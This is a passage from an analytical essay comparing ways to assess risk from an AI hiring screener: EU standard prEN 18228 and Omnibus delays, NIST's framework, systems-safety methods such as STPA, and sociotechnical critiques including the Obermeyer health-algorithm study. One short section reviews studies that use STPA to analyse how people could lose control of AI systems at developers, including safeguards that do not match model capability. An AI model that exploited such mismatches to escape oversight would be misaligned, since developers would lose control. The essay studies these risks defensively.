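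The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reports that the drafters finished prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission. The public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments and vote, began in May. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), took comments until 9 July. Germany's, DIN, took comments on a German and English edition from September to 11 November. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the outcome by early December, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

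Critics may have less influence over the final text than one would expect from an "enquiry". CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut that lets CEN and CENELEC publish without a formal vote after a positive enquiry. They would then deal with the comments in the next version.

The missing standards helped delay the law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It set fixed dates instead of following the Commission's original idea. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes that idea as a delay linked to readiness.

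| High-risk AI | Earlier date | Position after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Outside the direct regime, with replacement rules due by August 2028 |

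The National Law Review confirms that employment systems are in the December 2027 group, so the screener's vendor doesn't yet have to comply with Article 9.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, the main group of products that the amendment moved out. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, including those on risk management, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. A commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped.

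### NIST's voluntary version

The American counterpart is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage, and the map function covers much the same ground as the opening steps of Article 9. An organisation writes down the system's intended purpose, its users, its setting, the laws and norms that apply, and its own assumptions. It then sets out which tasks the system performs, compares expected benefits with costs, looks for risks in components from other companies, and describes the likely effects on individuals, groups, communities and society. The organisation should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the system.

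Mapping is in some ways broader than Article 9. Both employers and vendors can do it, and an employer would be better placed to describe its recruiters' workload. Comparing benefits with costs also involves considering whether the employer needs a screener, which Article 9 does not require. Like the European draft, NIST's framework lets the organisation decide how much risk is tolerable. The main weakness is that an organisation can skip any step it finds awkward.

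NIST published the framework in January 2023 and added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, a September 2026 analysis of the EU's high-risk requirements, still cites version 1.0, which suggests that no new edition had replaced it by then.

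### Rights and injuries

Product-safety methods developed around physical injuries such as burns, crushed fingers and electric shocks. prEN 18228 takes its definition of harm from an international guide on safety, but removes damage to property and the environment and adds interference with fundamental rights. Many human rights lawyers would object to putting physical injury and interference with rights on the same scale. An engineer can reasonably accept a machine that bruises one user in a million, but it sounds quite different to say that a screener discriminates against an acceptable number of women.

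Discrimination also often can't be seen in a single case. An assessor can see a burn on one person's hand, but can learn almost nothing from one rejected applicant with a career break. The evidence comes from comparing groups, so an analysis that follows one person from hazard to harm can miss it.

The draft addresses this in an annex on fundamental rights. According to the contents list in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the annex covers who has a legal obligation to respect a right, the scope, strength and character of the protection, and how to assess the extent of an interference. Severity does not have to be expressed as a number. The draft's definitions separate absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency, from qualified rights, which others may lawfully interfere with under certain conditions. Under these definitions, some rights bind private companies as well as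 governments, for instance through laws against discrimination.

This reply is better than it may look, because courts already do a kind of weighing for qualified rights. They ask whether an interference is justified, not how often it happens. If the screener's treatment of gaps puts women at a disadvantage, the practice is lawful under EU equality law only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The provider could not defend it by showing that it affects only 15 applicants in 1,000. The provider can adopt that legal test as its criterion and still use the rest of the process to find and fix the fault.

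Absolute rights are harder to handle, because no interference with them is acceptable, yet no safeguard reduces a risk to zero. A provider can refuse to trade such a right against anything, but it must still decide how sure it needs to be that its system won't violate the right. It can reasonably make that judgement about evidence in a risk assessment.

Two weaknesses remain. The first is that the annex is informative, which means providers can comply with the standard without following it. The second is that whether an interference is justified often depends on the job. An employer may have a good reason to ask a surgeon about recent practice but no good reason to ask a receptionist. The vendor sells to employers hiring for either job, so it can't decide in advance whether the interference is justified.

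### Too heavy or too light

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act is too demanding, and that the Omnibus only postponed faults that lie in the law's design. Its standards cover sectors so different that one that works in healthcare may mean almost nothing in education. Products under several EU laws need overlapping assessments, and few outside bodies are qualified to carry them out. Complicated rules favour companies with lawyers and money, and she doubts that rules which companies apply inconsistently protect anyone's rights.

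Trade unions have the opposite complaint. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a forklift with AI emergency braking. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. Since the Omnibus, the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to such systems, and the replacement requirements may not arrive until August 2028. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee. In *The AI Omnibus*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch also treats the amendment as deregulation and complains that it weakens public transparency.

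Raposo is right about the standards, and prEN 18228 is a good example. The draft can cover every sector partly because it leaves out the acceptable levels of risk, which a small vendor would most like to know. Her point about scarce assessment bodies is weaker for recruitment software, because the provider assesses it. She also gives no figures for the cost of compliance, so it is hard to say that the burden is too great.

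The unions' case is strongest on the gap before machinery law has equivalent rules. Moving machinery to that law could work well once the rules exist, but a forklift sold in 2027 may still be in a warehouse ten years later. Both sides object to the same uncertainty. Ståhl and Romani say that manufacturers, too, need to know which requirements will apply. A finished standard with worked examples for each sector would answer much of Raposo's complaint without taking anything away from workers.

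### What this view would record for the screener

The vendor's file would open with the screener's intended purpose, including a maximum workload for recruiters, and would list the people at risk. Many applicants would qualify as vulnerable, because the draft's definition can include people whose livelihood depends on a system's decisions and mentions job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability.

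The entry on career breaks would show how the model's treatment of employment gaps leads to a lost interview. Suppose the vendor had decided in advance that recruiters should wrongly reject no more than 5% of the applicants in any listed group, counting both suitable and unsuitable applicants in the total. In the trial at a customer, recruiters wrongly reject 15 of 50 applicants, or 30%. The vendor hides employment dates from the model, repeats the trial with 50 new applicants and finds 3 wrong rejections, or 6%. It then adds a second recruiter who can't see the recommendation, and in the next trial it finds 1 wrong rejection among 50 applicants, or 2%.

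One wrong rejection in 50 is weak evidence for recording the risk as acceptable. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 11%, so the true rate could be twice the limit. Six wrong rejections among 300 applicants would give the same 2% rate with an upper bound of about 4%, which would meet the criterion. The file should include the trial size next to the result, and the plan for monitoring after sale should specify how employers will report wrong rejections they discover later.

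All these figures would come from a customer that kept to the stated workload. If another employer buys the screener and doubles the number of files per recruiter, the vendor may have listed this as foreseeable misuse, but its documentation will not include measurements of what happens there. It also will not record why that employer set such a target or who in the company could have changed it.

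## The case for assessing the people and organisations that control the system

Systems-safety researchers would begin by assessing the employer that doubled its recruiters' workload. They study accidents in aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, and argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, rules and machines, so checking each part separately cannot establish it.

If someone mounts a thermostat on a sunny wall, for example, it switches off the heating in a cold room even though the thermostat, boiler and radiators all work, so more reliable parts wouldn't fix the problem.

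### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow made this argument famous in *Normal Accidents* (1984), five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a plant with many closely linked parts, small events can combine in ways that no designer foresaw, and do so faster than operators can understand. Perrow called such accidents normal because the system's design makes them possible, even if they are rare. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites his complaint that analysts often multiply the low failure probabilities of separate components and then ignore the tiny result.

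Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose a wrong rejection stands only if two recruiters both miss it. On four days out of five, each of them misses 10% of wrong rejections. On the fifth day there is a deadline, and each misses 60%. Each recruiter's average is 20%, so an analyst who multiplies the averages expects both to miss 4%. The true figure is twice as high:

$$0.8 \times 0.1^2 + 0.2 \times 0.6^2 = 0.08$$

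The deadline weakens both checks at once, and an analyst who studies the recruiters separately won't notice it.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described how people under pressure to save money and effort keep adjusting how they work. For example, a recruiter who has just seen fifty correct rejections in a row will probably read the next one faster. Each adjustment makes sense to the person who makes it, but together they weaken the defences. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes Rasmussen's remark that investigators often conclude an accident was "waiting for its release". Rasmussen thought this drift was predictable, so an organisation can watch for it.

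Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, turned these ideas into a method. She treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or software, acts on a process, receives feedback from it and relies on a model of it. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong. Perrow thought some technologies were too dangerous to run under any management. Leveson is more optimistic and expects engineers to find and remove many unsafe interactions in advance.

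### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had put new, larger engines on an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, it added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to bring it up.

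An investigator looking for a broken part would find the sensor. But the software did what its specification required, and sensors fail often enough that designers should plan for it. Leveson's approach is to ask what each controller knew and could do:

- The software acted on a single sensor, so it had no means of detecting a false reading.
- The pilots lacked a correct model of the aircraft. Kroll and colleagues write that the system differed in key ways from an earlier version on a military tanker, and that nobody told the pilots about the differences.
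- The regulators had evidence about a different aircraft, because Boeing argued that the system's good record on the tanker was sufficient.
- Boeing's managers were under pressure to compete. Dobbe writes that the company bypassed checks on how the new engines would affect the automatic controls.

A better sensor might have prevented both crashes, but it would have left the last three problems in place.

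The Boeing case is evidence that an organisation's incentives affect whether anyone does a careful analysis and whether anyone acts on it. It doesn't prove that only systems safety could have found the danger, because a careful conventional analysis should also have flagged software that could push the plane's nose down based on one sensor's reading. The case is also a warning about relying on evidence from another setting. The screener's vendor would repeat Boeing's argument if it used a successful trial at one employer to reassure another whose recruiters handle three hundred files a day.

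### Carrying the argument over to AI

Dobbe applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Another concerns software. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software-related accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements rather than to errors in the code that implemented them.

Dobbe's most telling example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a system that classified people by risk. Some families lost their homes. A controller needs a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the process and a model of it. Dobbe argues that the authorities could act, but they relied on illegitimate information, had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family, and set no limit that ruled out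 unjustified accusations. Testing the classifier's accuracy could have revealed how many accusations were false, but not why they were so hard to undo.

Kroll and colleagues look at the organisations that build AI. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from earlier disasters:

| Lesson | Earlier case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold, but their warnings did not decide the matter | Developers treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
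| Incentives | Boeing cut back safety work on the 737 MAX | Managers reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers can't block a launch |
| Permanent rush | The US Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine Scorpion, which later sank | Companies describe AI as a race and release test versions that others come to depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in its risk model after a test showed it was vulnerable to rising interest rates | Companies sideline research on harms or send it through lawyers and press officers |
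| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl's operators insisted that they had followed procedure | Developers add filters and treat them as a substitute for governing the system |
| Kicking the can | Investigators put most of the blame for the Air France 447 crash on the pilots | Providers rely on a "human in the loop", who then takes the blame |

All six cases are disasters that researchers examined afterwards. Many organisations rush, reward growth and dislike bad news without ever having a disaster, and Kroll and colleagues write that these conditions are widespread in information technology. An assessor therefore can't use the list to estimate how much more likely a rushed company is to cause harm. The list is more useful as a source of scenarios the assessor might not otherwise have thought of, such as a recruiter noticing a pattern in the rejections and deciding not to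 mention it.

### STPA on the recruitment screener

Leveson and John Thomas's handbook sets out the four steps of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts them to AI by working through a sepsis warning for premature babies, an automatic insulin pump and an image generator for storyboards. Here are the same steps for the screener.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is a violation of something that a stakeholder values. It doesn't have to be an injury, which makes STPA easier to apply to hiring than many older methods. The analyst might list three losses:

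- L1: A suitable applicant loses a fair chance at a job.
- L2: A group of applicants suffers unlawful discrimination.
- L3: The employer misses people it needs.

The analyst then describes the hazards as states that the system should never be in, and draws a boundary around what the people involved can control. Rismani and colleagues compare this with repairing a roof. The builders can put a fence around the roof they are working on, but not around the neighbour's. For the screener, the hazards could be:

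- H1: The employer rejects people whom nobody has properly judged against the job's requirements (L1, L3).
- H2: The screener marks down a group for something irrelevant to the job (L1, L2, L3).
- H3: Nobody can discover and reverse a wrong rejection before the job is filled (L1, L2, L3).

A test of the model could reveal H2. The other two are states of the employer's hiring process and could occur with any model.

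**The control structure.** Next, the analyst maps who controls what and what feedback they get. Analysts usually draw a diagram with the most powerful controllers at the top, but a table can hold the same information:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback needed | Feedback available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Orders the vendor to correct faults | Reports of unfair rejections | Documents on request, few complaints |
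| Vendor | Updates the model and its instructions | Wrong rejections in each group | Its own tests |
| Management | Sets recruiters' targets | How many wrong rejections recruiters accept | Files per day |
| Management | Pauses the screener or keeps it running | Signs that its errors have changed | The vendor's release notes |
| Recruiter | Accepts or overrules a recommendation | Whether rejected applicants were suitable | Almost none |
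| Screener | Recommends an interview or a rejection | Whether its recommendation was right | None until the vendor updates it |

The last two columns show that nobody regularly learns about suitable applicants whom the employer rejected, although everyone has some information about speed or accuracy in tests.

The roles in the table can also change. Rismani and colleagues point out that the sepsis warning nominally supports physicians but in effect controls them if the hospital makes its use compulsory. The same could happen to recruiters if management sets a target they can reach only by accepting whatever the screener recommends.

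**Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analyst asks how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities:

| Kind | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fails to take a needed action | A recruiter does not overrule a wrong rejection | H1 |
| Someone takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances | Management raises the target to 300 files a day while recruiters are the only check | H1 |
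| Someone acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The vendor corrects a fault with career breaks after the employer has filled the jobs | H3 |
| Someone stops too soon or continues too long | Management ends second readings after one quiet month | H1, H3 |

A complete entry gives the controller, the action, the kind of error, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances matter because a target of 300 files would be harmless if the recruiters were only checking that each file had a phone number. With six control actions and four kinds of error, the analyst has 24 questions, each of which can have several answers or none.

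**A loss scenario.** Finally, the analyst works out how an unsafe action could come about. Take the decision to raise the target.

The vendor switches to a new version of the model. It still makes 40 errors in 1,000 recommendations, so the vendor's main test shows no change. But 20 of those errors are now wrong rejections of people with career breaks. The vendor mentions changes to "employment history" in a release note, which goes to the employer's IT department and never reaches the recruiters.

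Meanwhile, management sees that recruiters rarely overrule the screener. It takes this as a sign that the screener is accurate and raises the target to 300 files a day, which leaves 96 seconds per file in an eight-hour day. Recruiters now have even less time to disagree, so they overrule the screener less often, which seems to confirm management's view. Rejected applicants get a standard email that doesn't mention the screener. Few complain, and the regulator doesn't hear about the problem.

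No part has broken. The model is as accurate as before, the vendor sent its note, the recruiters met their target and management saved money. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining, updates and wider use were a recurring source of such scenarios in AI, because they can change a system faster than people adapt the safeguards designed for an earlier version.

The analyst turns the scenario into requirements, each with an owner:

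- The vendor compares wrong rejections by group before it releases a new version, and sends the results to the manager who sets recruiters' targets.
- That manager keeps within the vendor's stated maximum workload and does not treat a low overrule rate as proof of accuracy.
- The head of recruitment has someone who can't see the recommendations re-read 60 rejected applications every month.
- The employer tells rejected applicants that it used a screener, and lets them ask for another reading before it fills the job.

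STPA doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios are. An employer with limited time still has to rank them, and for that it needs the likelihoods and consequences in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

### Can a single factor add the missing people?

Flehmig and colleagues try to connect the two traditions with their alignment factor, which has a technical, a human and an organisational part:

$$R = STA \times \{\langle s_i, f_i, c_i \rangle\}, \qquad STA = f(STA_{tech}, STA_{human}, STA_{org})$$

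Here $f_i$ is the likelihood of a scenario and $c_i$ its consequences. The technical score would reflect factors such as how clearly the developers explain the AI system's limits. The human score would include operators' competence and trust, and the organisational score would include training and safety culture.

An assessor can't yet calculate it, because Flehmig and colleagues don't specify a scale for measuring the three scores or the function that combines them. They say that "×" stands for interaction. Their case study of hydrogen fuelling compares two designs in words and assigns neither a value. They acknowledge that this falls short of formal validation.

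The range of 0 to 2 is also a problem if readers treat the formula as ordinary multiplication. The worst possible alignment could only double a risk, though good alignment could cut it to almost nothing. Suppose recruiters with ten files a day accept 5 of the 40 wrong recommendations and recruiters with three hundred accept 35. The heavier workload has multiplied the errors that get through by seven, well above the formula's maximum of two.

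Flehmig and colleagues rightly point out that a safeguard such as a new monitor can increase risk if it makes the operators' work harder, but an ordinary calculation can show this. Suppose the AI system warns of 90% of dangerous leaks and operators respond properly to 90% of the warnings, and so deal with 81% of leaks. A monitor raises the share of leaks with a warning to 98%, but it also causes false alarms, and operators now respond properly to only 80% of warnings. They therefore deal with 78% of leaks, fewer than before. To calculate this, the assessor has to measure how operators respond with the monitor in place, but does not need to add a factor to the equation. Flehmig and colleagues concede that the traditional equation can capture such effects, but worry that assessors will neglect them. Requiring an entry for human response in every scenario would address that worry more directly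 than an extra factor.

### Does wider analysis find more?

The best controlled comparison, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), did not involve AI. In the experiment, 21 engineering and computing students worked in three groups of seven. The groups analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings, using a different method each time. The methods were STPA, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, the analyst asks how each part of a system could fail. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it.

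| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Students using STPA found about 36% more requirements than those using FMEA and took 23% longer, so they found slightly more per minute. However, they nearly reached the two-hour limit for each task. The comparison uses three group reports per method, and "all" requirements means those found with at least one of the three methods, so the number missed by all three is unknown. The tasks also concerned technical controllers, so they can't show whether STPA is better for finding a bad recruitment target.

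*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters, and a film-maker's use of the finished tool. FMEA produced 47 possible failures (22, 14 and 11 across the three stages), and STPA produced the same number of unsafe control actions (22, 16 and 9).

The totals mean little, since the same lead analyst did all six analyses and did not try to make the lists complete. The findings themselves are more informative. Both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA drew attention to how teams dealt with each other, for example when ethics staff send their filtering requirements to the product team too late. FMEA, however, includes a ranking, for which the analyst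 scores each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores.

Developers of more elaborate methods tend to report that their methods find even more hazards. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with a version that also covers the development process and the inner functions of the machine-learning component. The extended version identified more hazards, causes and remedies, but was more complex and took longer. This is to be expected when analysts examine more, and it doesn't show that the additional hazards were worth finding.

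The evidence supports the claim that analysts who use STPA to map control and feedback notice problems between people and teams that they would probably miss by examining the parts one by one. That is a good reason to use STPA for the screener, because much of the risk comes from who sets the targets and who never hears about mistakes. No study here followed organisations to see whether those that used STPA harmed fewer people.

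### Loss of control and responsibility inside a developer

Systems-safety researchers disagree about whether to apply these ideas to the most extreme risks. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself, or that concern hypothetical future inventions. They think these questions distract from how harm arises in particular, existing systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) does apply the same methods to extreme risks, using STPA to sort the ways people could lose control of a system that contains AI.

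*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses published documents to examine a typical AI developer whose staff use AI agents. The documents name nobody responsible for four important control actions: maintaining the access rules, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a deployment. The companies may well have people in these roles without saying so, but outsiders can't check.

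Kroll and colleagues' objection is fair when a forecast mentions no particular organisation, use or sequence of events. It is much less persuasive against Carlucci and colleagues, who name controllers, actions and losses as Leveson's method requires. One hazard they identify is safeguards that don't match what the model can do. An assessor can't detect that mismatch without testing the model, so a systems assessment has to include capability tests as well as an analysis of who controls the system.

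The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers a partial answer to the problem of unnamed owners. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

- risk oversight, meaning supervision of how the company assesses and reduces risk;
- risk ownership, meaning day-to-day management of the risk;
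- support and monitoring for the people who do that work;
- risk assurance, meaning a check for the company's leadership on whether the process is adequate.

Providers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The duty to promote that culture is the hardest to inspect. Kroll and colleagues warn that a company can't install a safety culture like software, and that an official critic achieves little without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. A regulator could at least ask for an example of the person responsible for assurance delaying a release.

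### Where to stop

One objection is that a systems analysis has no clear stopping point. The recruiters answer to management, management answers to shareholders, and the applicants' career breaks are partly related to the price of childcare. A vendor could reasonably complain that the analysis has grown far beyond the screener it set out to assess.

Leveson's followers have an answer to this. Kroll and colleagues would include as much of a system's development, operation and management as an assessor needs to trace the paths to defined losses. Dobbe would draw the boundary around conditions that designers have some control over. These tests can conflict. Management's target lies on a path to a loss, but the vendor doesn't control it, and a vendor that used only Dobbe's test could leave it out. Dobbe recognises this, and says that the analysis must also address the institutions around the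 product. An assessor could combine the two approaches in four rules:

1. Include a person or organisation only if you can write down how one of their actions, or a failure to act, leads to a listed loss.
2. If that person is outside your control, write down what you need from them, send it to them and stop there. The vendor states a maximum workload and the employer confirms that it will keep to it.
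3. Stop adding detail when dividing a controller into smaller parts no longer changes any safety requirement.
4. Reopen the analysis when the model, the workload, the type of job or the people in charge change.

Under these rules, the analysis covers the employer's treatment of career breaks but not the price of childcare, which nobody involved in hiring can change.

Even with the rules, Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same documents. For a system that could do serious harm, it would make sense for a second analyst to draw the structure independently and compare the two versions before anyone lists unsafe actions.

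The time required is a more manageable problem. In the text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, so STPA at all three stages would take 30 to 36 hours. They had also interviewed eight developers and evaluators and held workshops with 15 artists. An employer already has access to its recruiters and its own targets, so it should need less time to gather information. A small firm could start with the recruiter's decision and the manager's target and leave the regulator for later.

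Finding the time may be harder in the companies that build AI. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Many described conflicting incentives, short deadlines and confusion about who was responsible. One ethics analyst called the job "work that can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch". The practitioners saw value in the structure that STPA and FMEA provide, but they had only a five-minute introduction or so to each, so their approval is weak evidence of how the methods would work in practice.

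The remaining danger is that a company fills in every table, files the result and changes nothing. Kroll and colleagues borrow the phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for this, and warn that a lot of irrelevant paperwork can be worse than none because it hides the real risks.

They find a more promising model in how large technology companies keep their websites running. Engineers and managers agree in advance how much downtime is tolerable. If a service exceeds that "error budget", the company delays new features. Managers can usually overrule the engineers, but they must do so openly and explain why afterwards. This works partly because downtime costs the company money, whereas a wrong rejection mostly harms the applicant. An employer may therefore need pressure from a regulator before it makes a similar commitment.

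Management could make a simple promise to pause the screener whenever the monthly re-reading of 60 rejected applications finds three or more wrong rejections. If 1% of rejections are wrong, this would happen by chance in about 2% of months, and if 10% are wrong, in about 95%. An inspector can then check whether the analysis is more than a formality by asking how often the limit was reached and whether management then paused the screener.

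## The case for starting from the people affected

The systems analysis of the screener does not include applicants among the controllers, because they control nothing, but they have the most to lose when the screener goes wrong. Some researchers in law, sociology and computer science would therefore start instead by finding out who bears the consequences and what those people stand to lose, and only then decide what to test in the model, the product or the organisation.

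The practical argument for starting from the people affected is that an assessor who begins with the technology tends to measure whatever it produces. A hiring screener produces recommendations, so the assessor counts the wrong ones and finds 40 errors in 1,000. That count combines mistaken interviews, which take half an hour of the employer's time, with mistaken rejections, which end an applicant's chance of the job. A rejected applicant may care less about the error rate than about whether anyone can correct the mistake before the employer hires somebody else.

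### Five ways to leave people out

Programmers often treat software as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. This abstraction lets a bank and a court use the same code. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that abstraction fails when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of the whole hiring process or court system. They describe five "traps", mostly with examples from American courts, where software predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing and a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial.

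The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the outcome. A vendor may guarantee that its scores treat Black and white defendants alike, but a judge who follows the scores only sometimes can undo the guarantee. The same could happen in hiring. Suppose the screener recommends rejecting 60% of applicants with a career break and 60% of those without one. If recruiters overrule 1 in 30 of the rejections in the first group and 1 in 10 in the second, the employer rejects 58% of the first group and 54% of the second.

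Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting where its assumptions don't hold. Selbst and colleagues give the example of light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed for West Africa. The equipment failed, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

The formalism trap is mistaking a formula for the whole of a social idea. American regulators see a warning sign when an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for another. A programmer can easily build that ratio into a model, but it is only the first step in a legal case. The employer can reply that its test is related to the job, and the applicant can then try to show that a less discriminatory test would have worked equally well.

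People also change their behaviour once a technology arrives, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. One American risk tool uses a questionnaire that asks defendants how many of their friends have been arrested. A defendant who guesses why the question is there has a good reason to lie, and the tool then uses answers its developers didn't expect.

The last one, the solutionism trap, is assuming that the answer must be a technology. If a state released everyone facing a non-violent charge by default, it would have much less need to predict who will miss a hearing.

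Selbst and colleagues suggest going through the traps in reverse, so that the first question is whether to build anything. The employer might instead handle its flood of applications by writing a clearer advert or hiring another recruiter. More recent papers continue this argument. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) cites scholars who call for "ethical refusal", in which developers decline to build some systems. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) extends the five traps to other fields, including AI safety.

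Selbst and colleagues call it a category error to describe a technology as fair apart from its social context. They are right about the word "fair", but testing a model on its own is still useful. If a hiring model marks down every career break, testers can find that fault without talking to any recruiters. They can't conclude that the employer hires fairly just because the vendor has fixed it.

### The argument in policy

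Data & Society, an American research institute where Selbst and boyd both held posts, turned this approach into advice for governments in May 2024. In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf ask what systems surround a technology, what problem it can solve, and who has power over whom. They argue that a developer's responsibility continues after people start using its product.

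One case is SepsisWatch, a machine-learning tool that helps staff at Duke University Hospital spot sepsis. Its designers planned around the doctors, but nurses and technicians did most of the work of dealing with the tool and interpreting its results for patients. The tool succeeded partly because the nurses and technicians worked out new routines.

In 2016 American lawmakers required home-care workers funded by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to log their activities in an app that tracks their location. They wanted to reduce waste and fraud. But much of caring for someone doesn't divide into separate tasks, and workers felt burdened and watched. An app can have these effects even when it records every visit correctly.

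Safeguards can also shift harm to people nobody had listed as affected. To filter toxic text from GPT-3, OpenAI hired an outsourcing firm whose workers in Kenya had to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. An assessor who considered only the chatbot's users would have recorded a clear improvement and missed the harm to these workers.

Chen and Metcalf chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. The next case is much stronger evidence.

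### A health tool that predicted cost accurately

Many American health systems give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This is expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for those above the 55th.

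The tool did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that people who cost more need more help. A standard check for bias asks whether patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Here $R$ is the score and $Y$ the outcome. The result depends on which outcome the tester chooses:

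| Outcome | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool passes when judged on cost but fails badly when judged on health, because a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that could explain the gap, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' attitudes to Black patients.

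They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the cut-off were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A more accurate prediction of cost would not have helped, since it would have reproduced the same gap in spending. To see what would help, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

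| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

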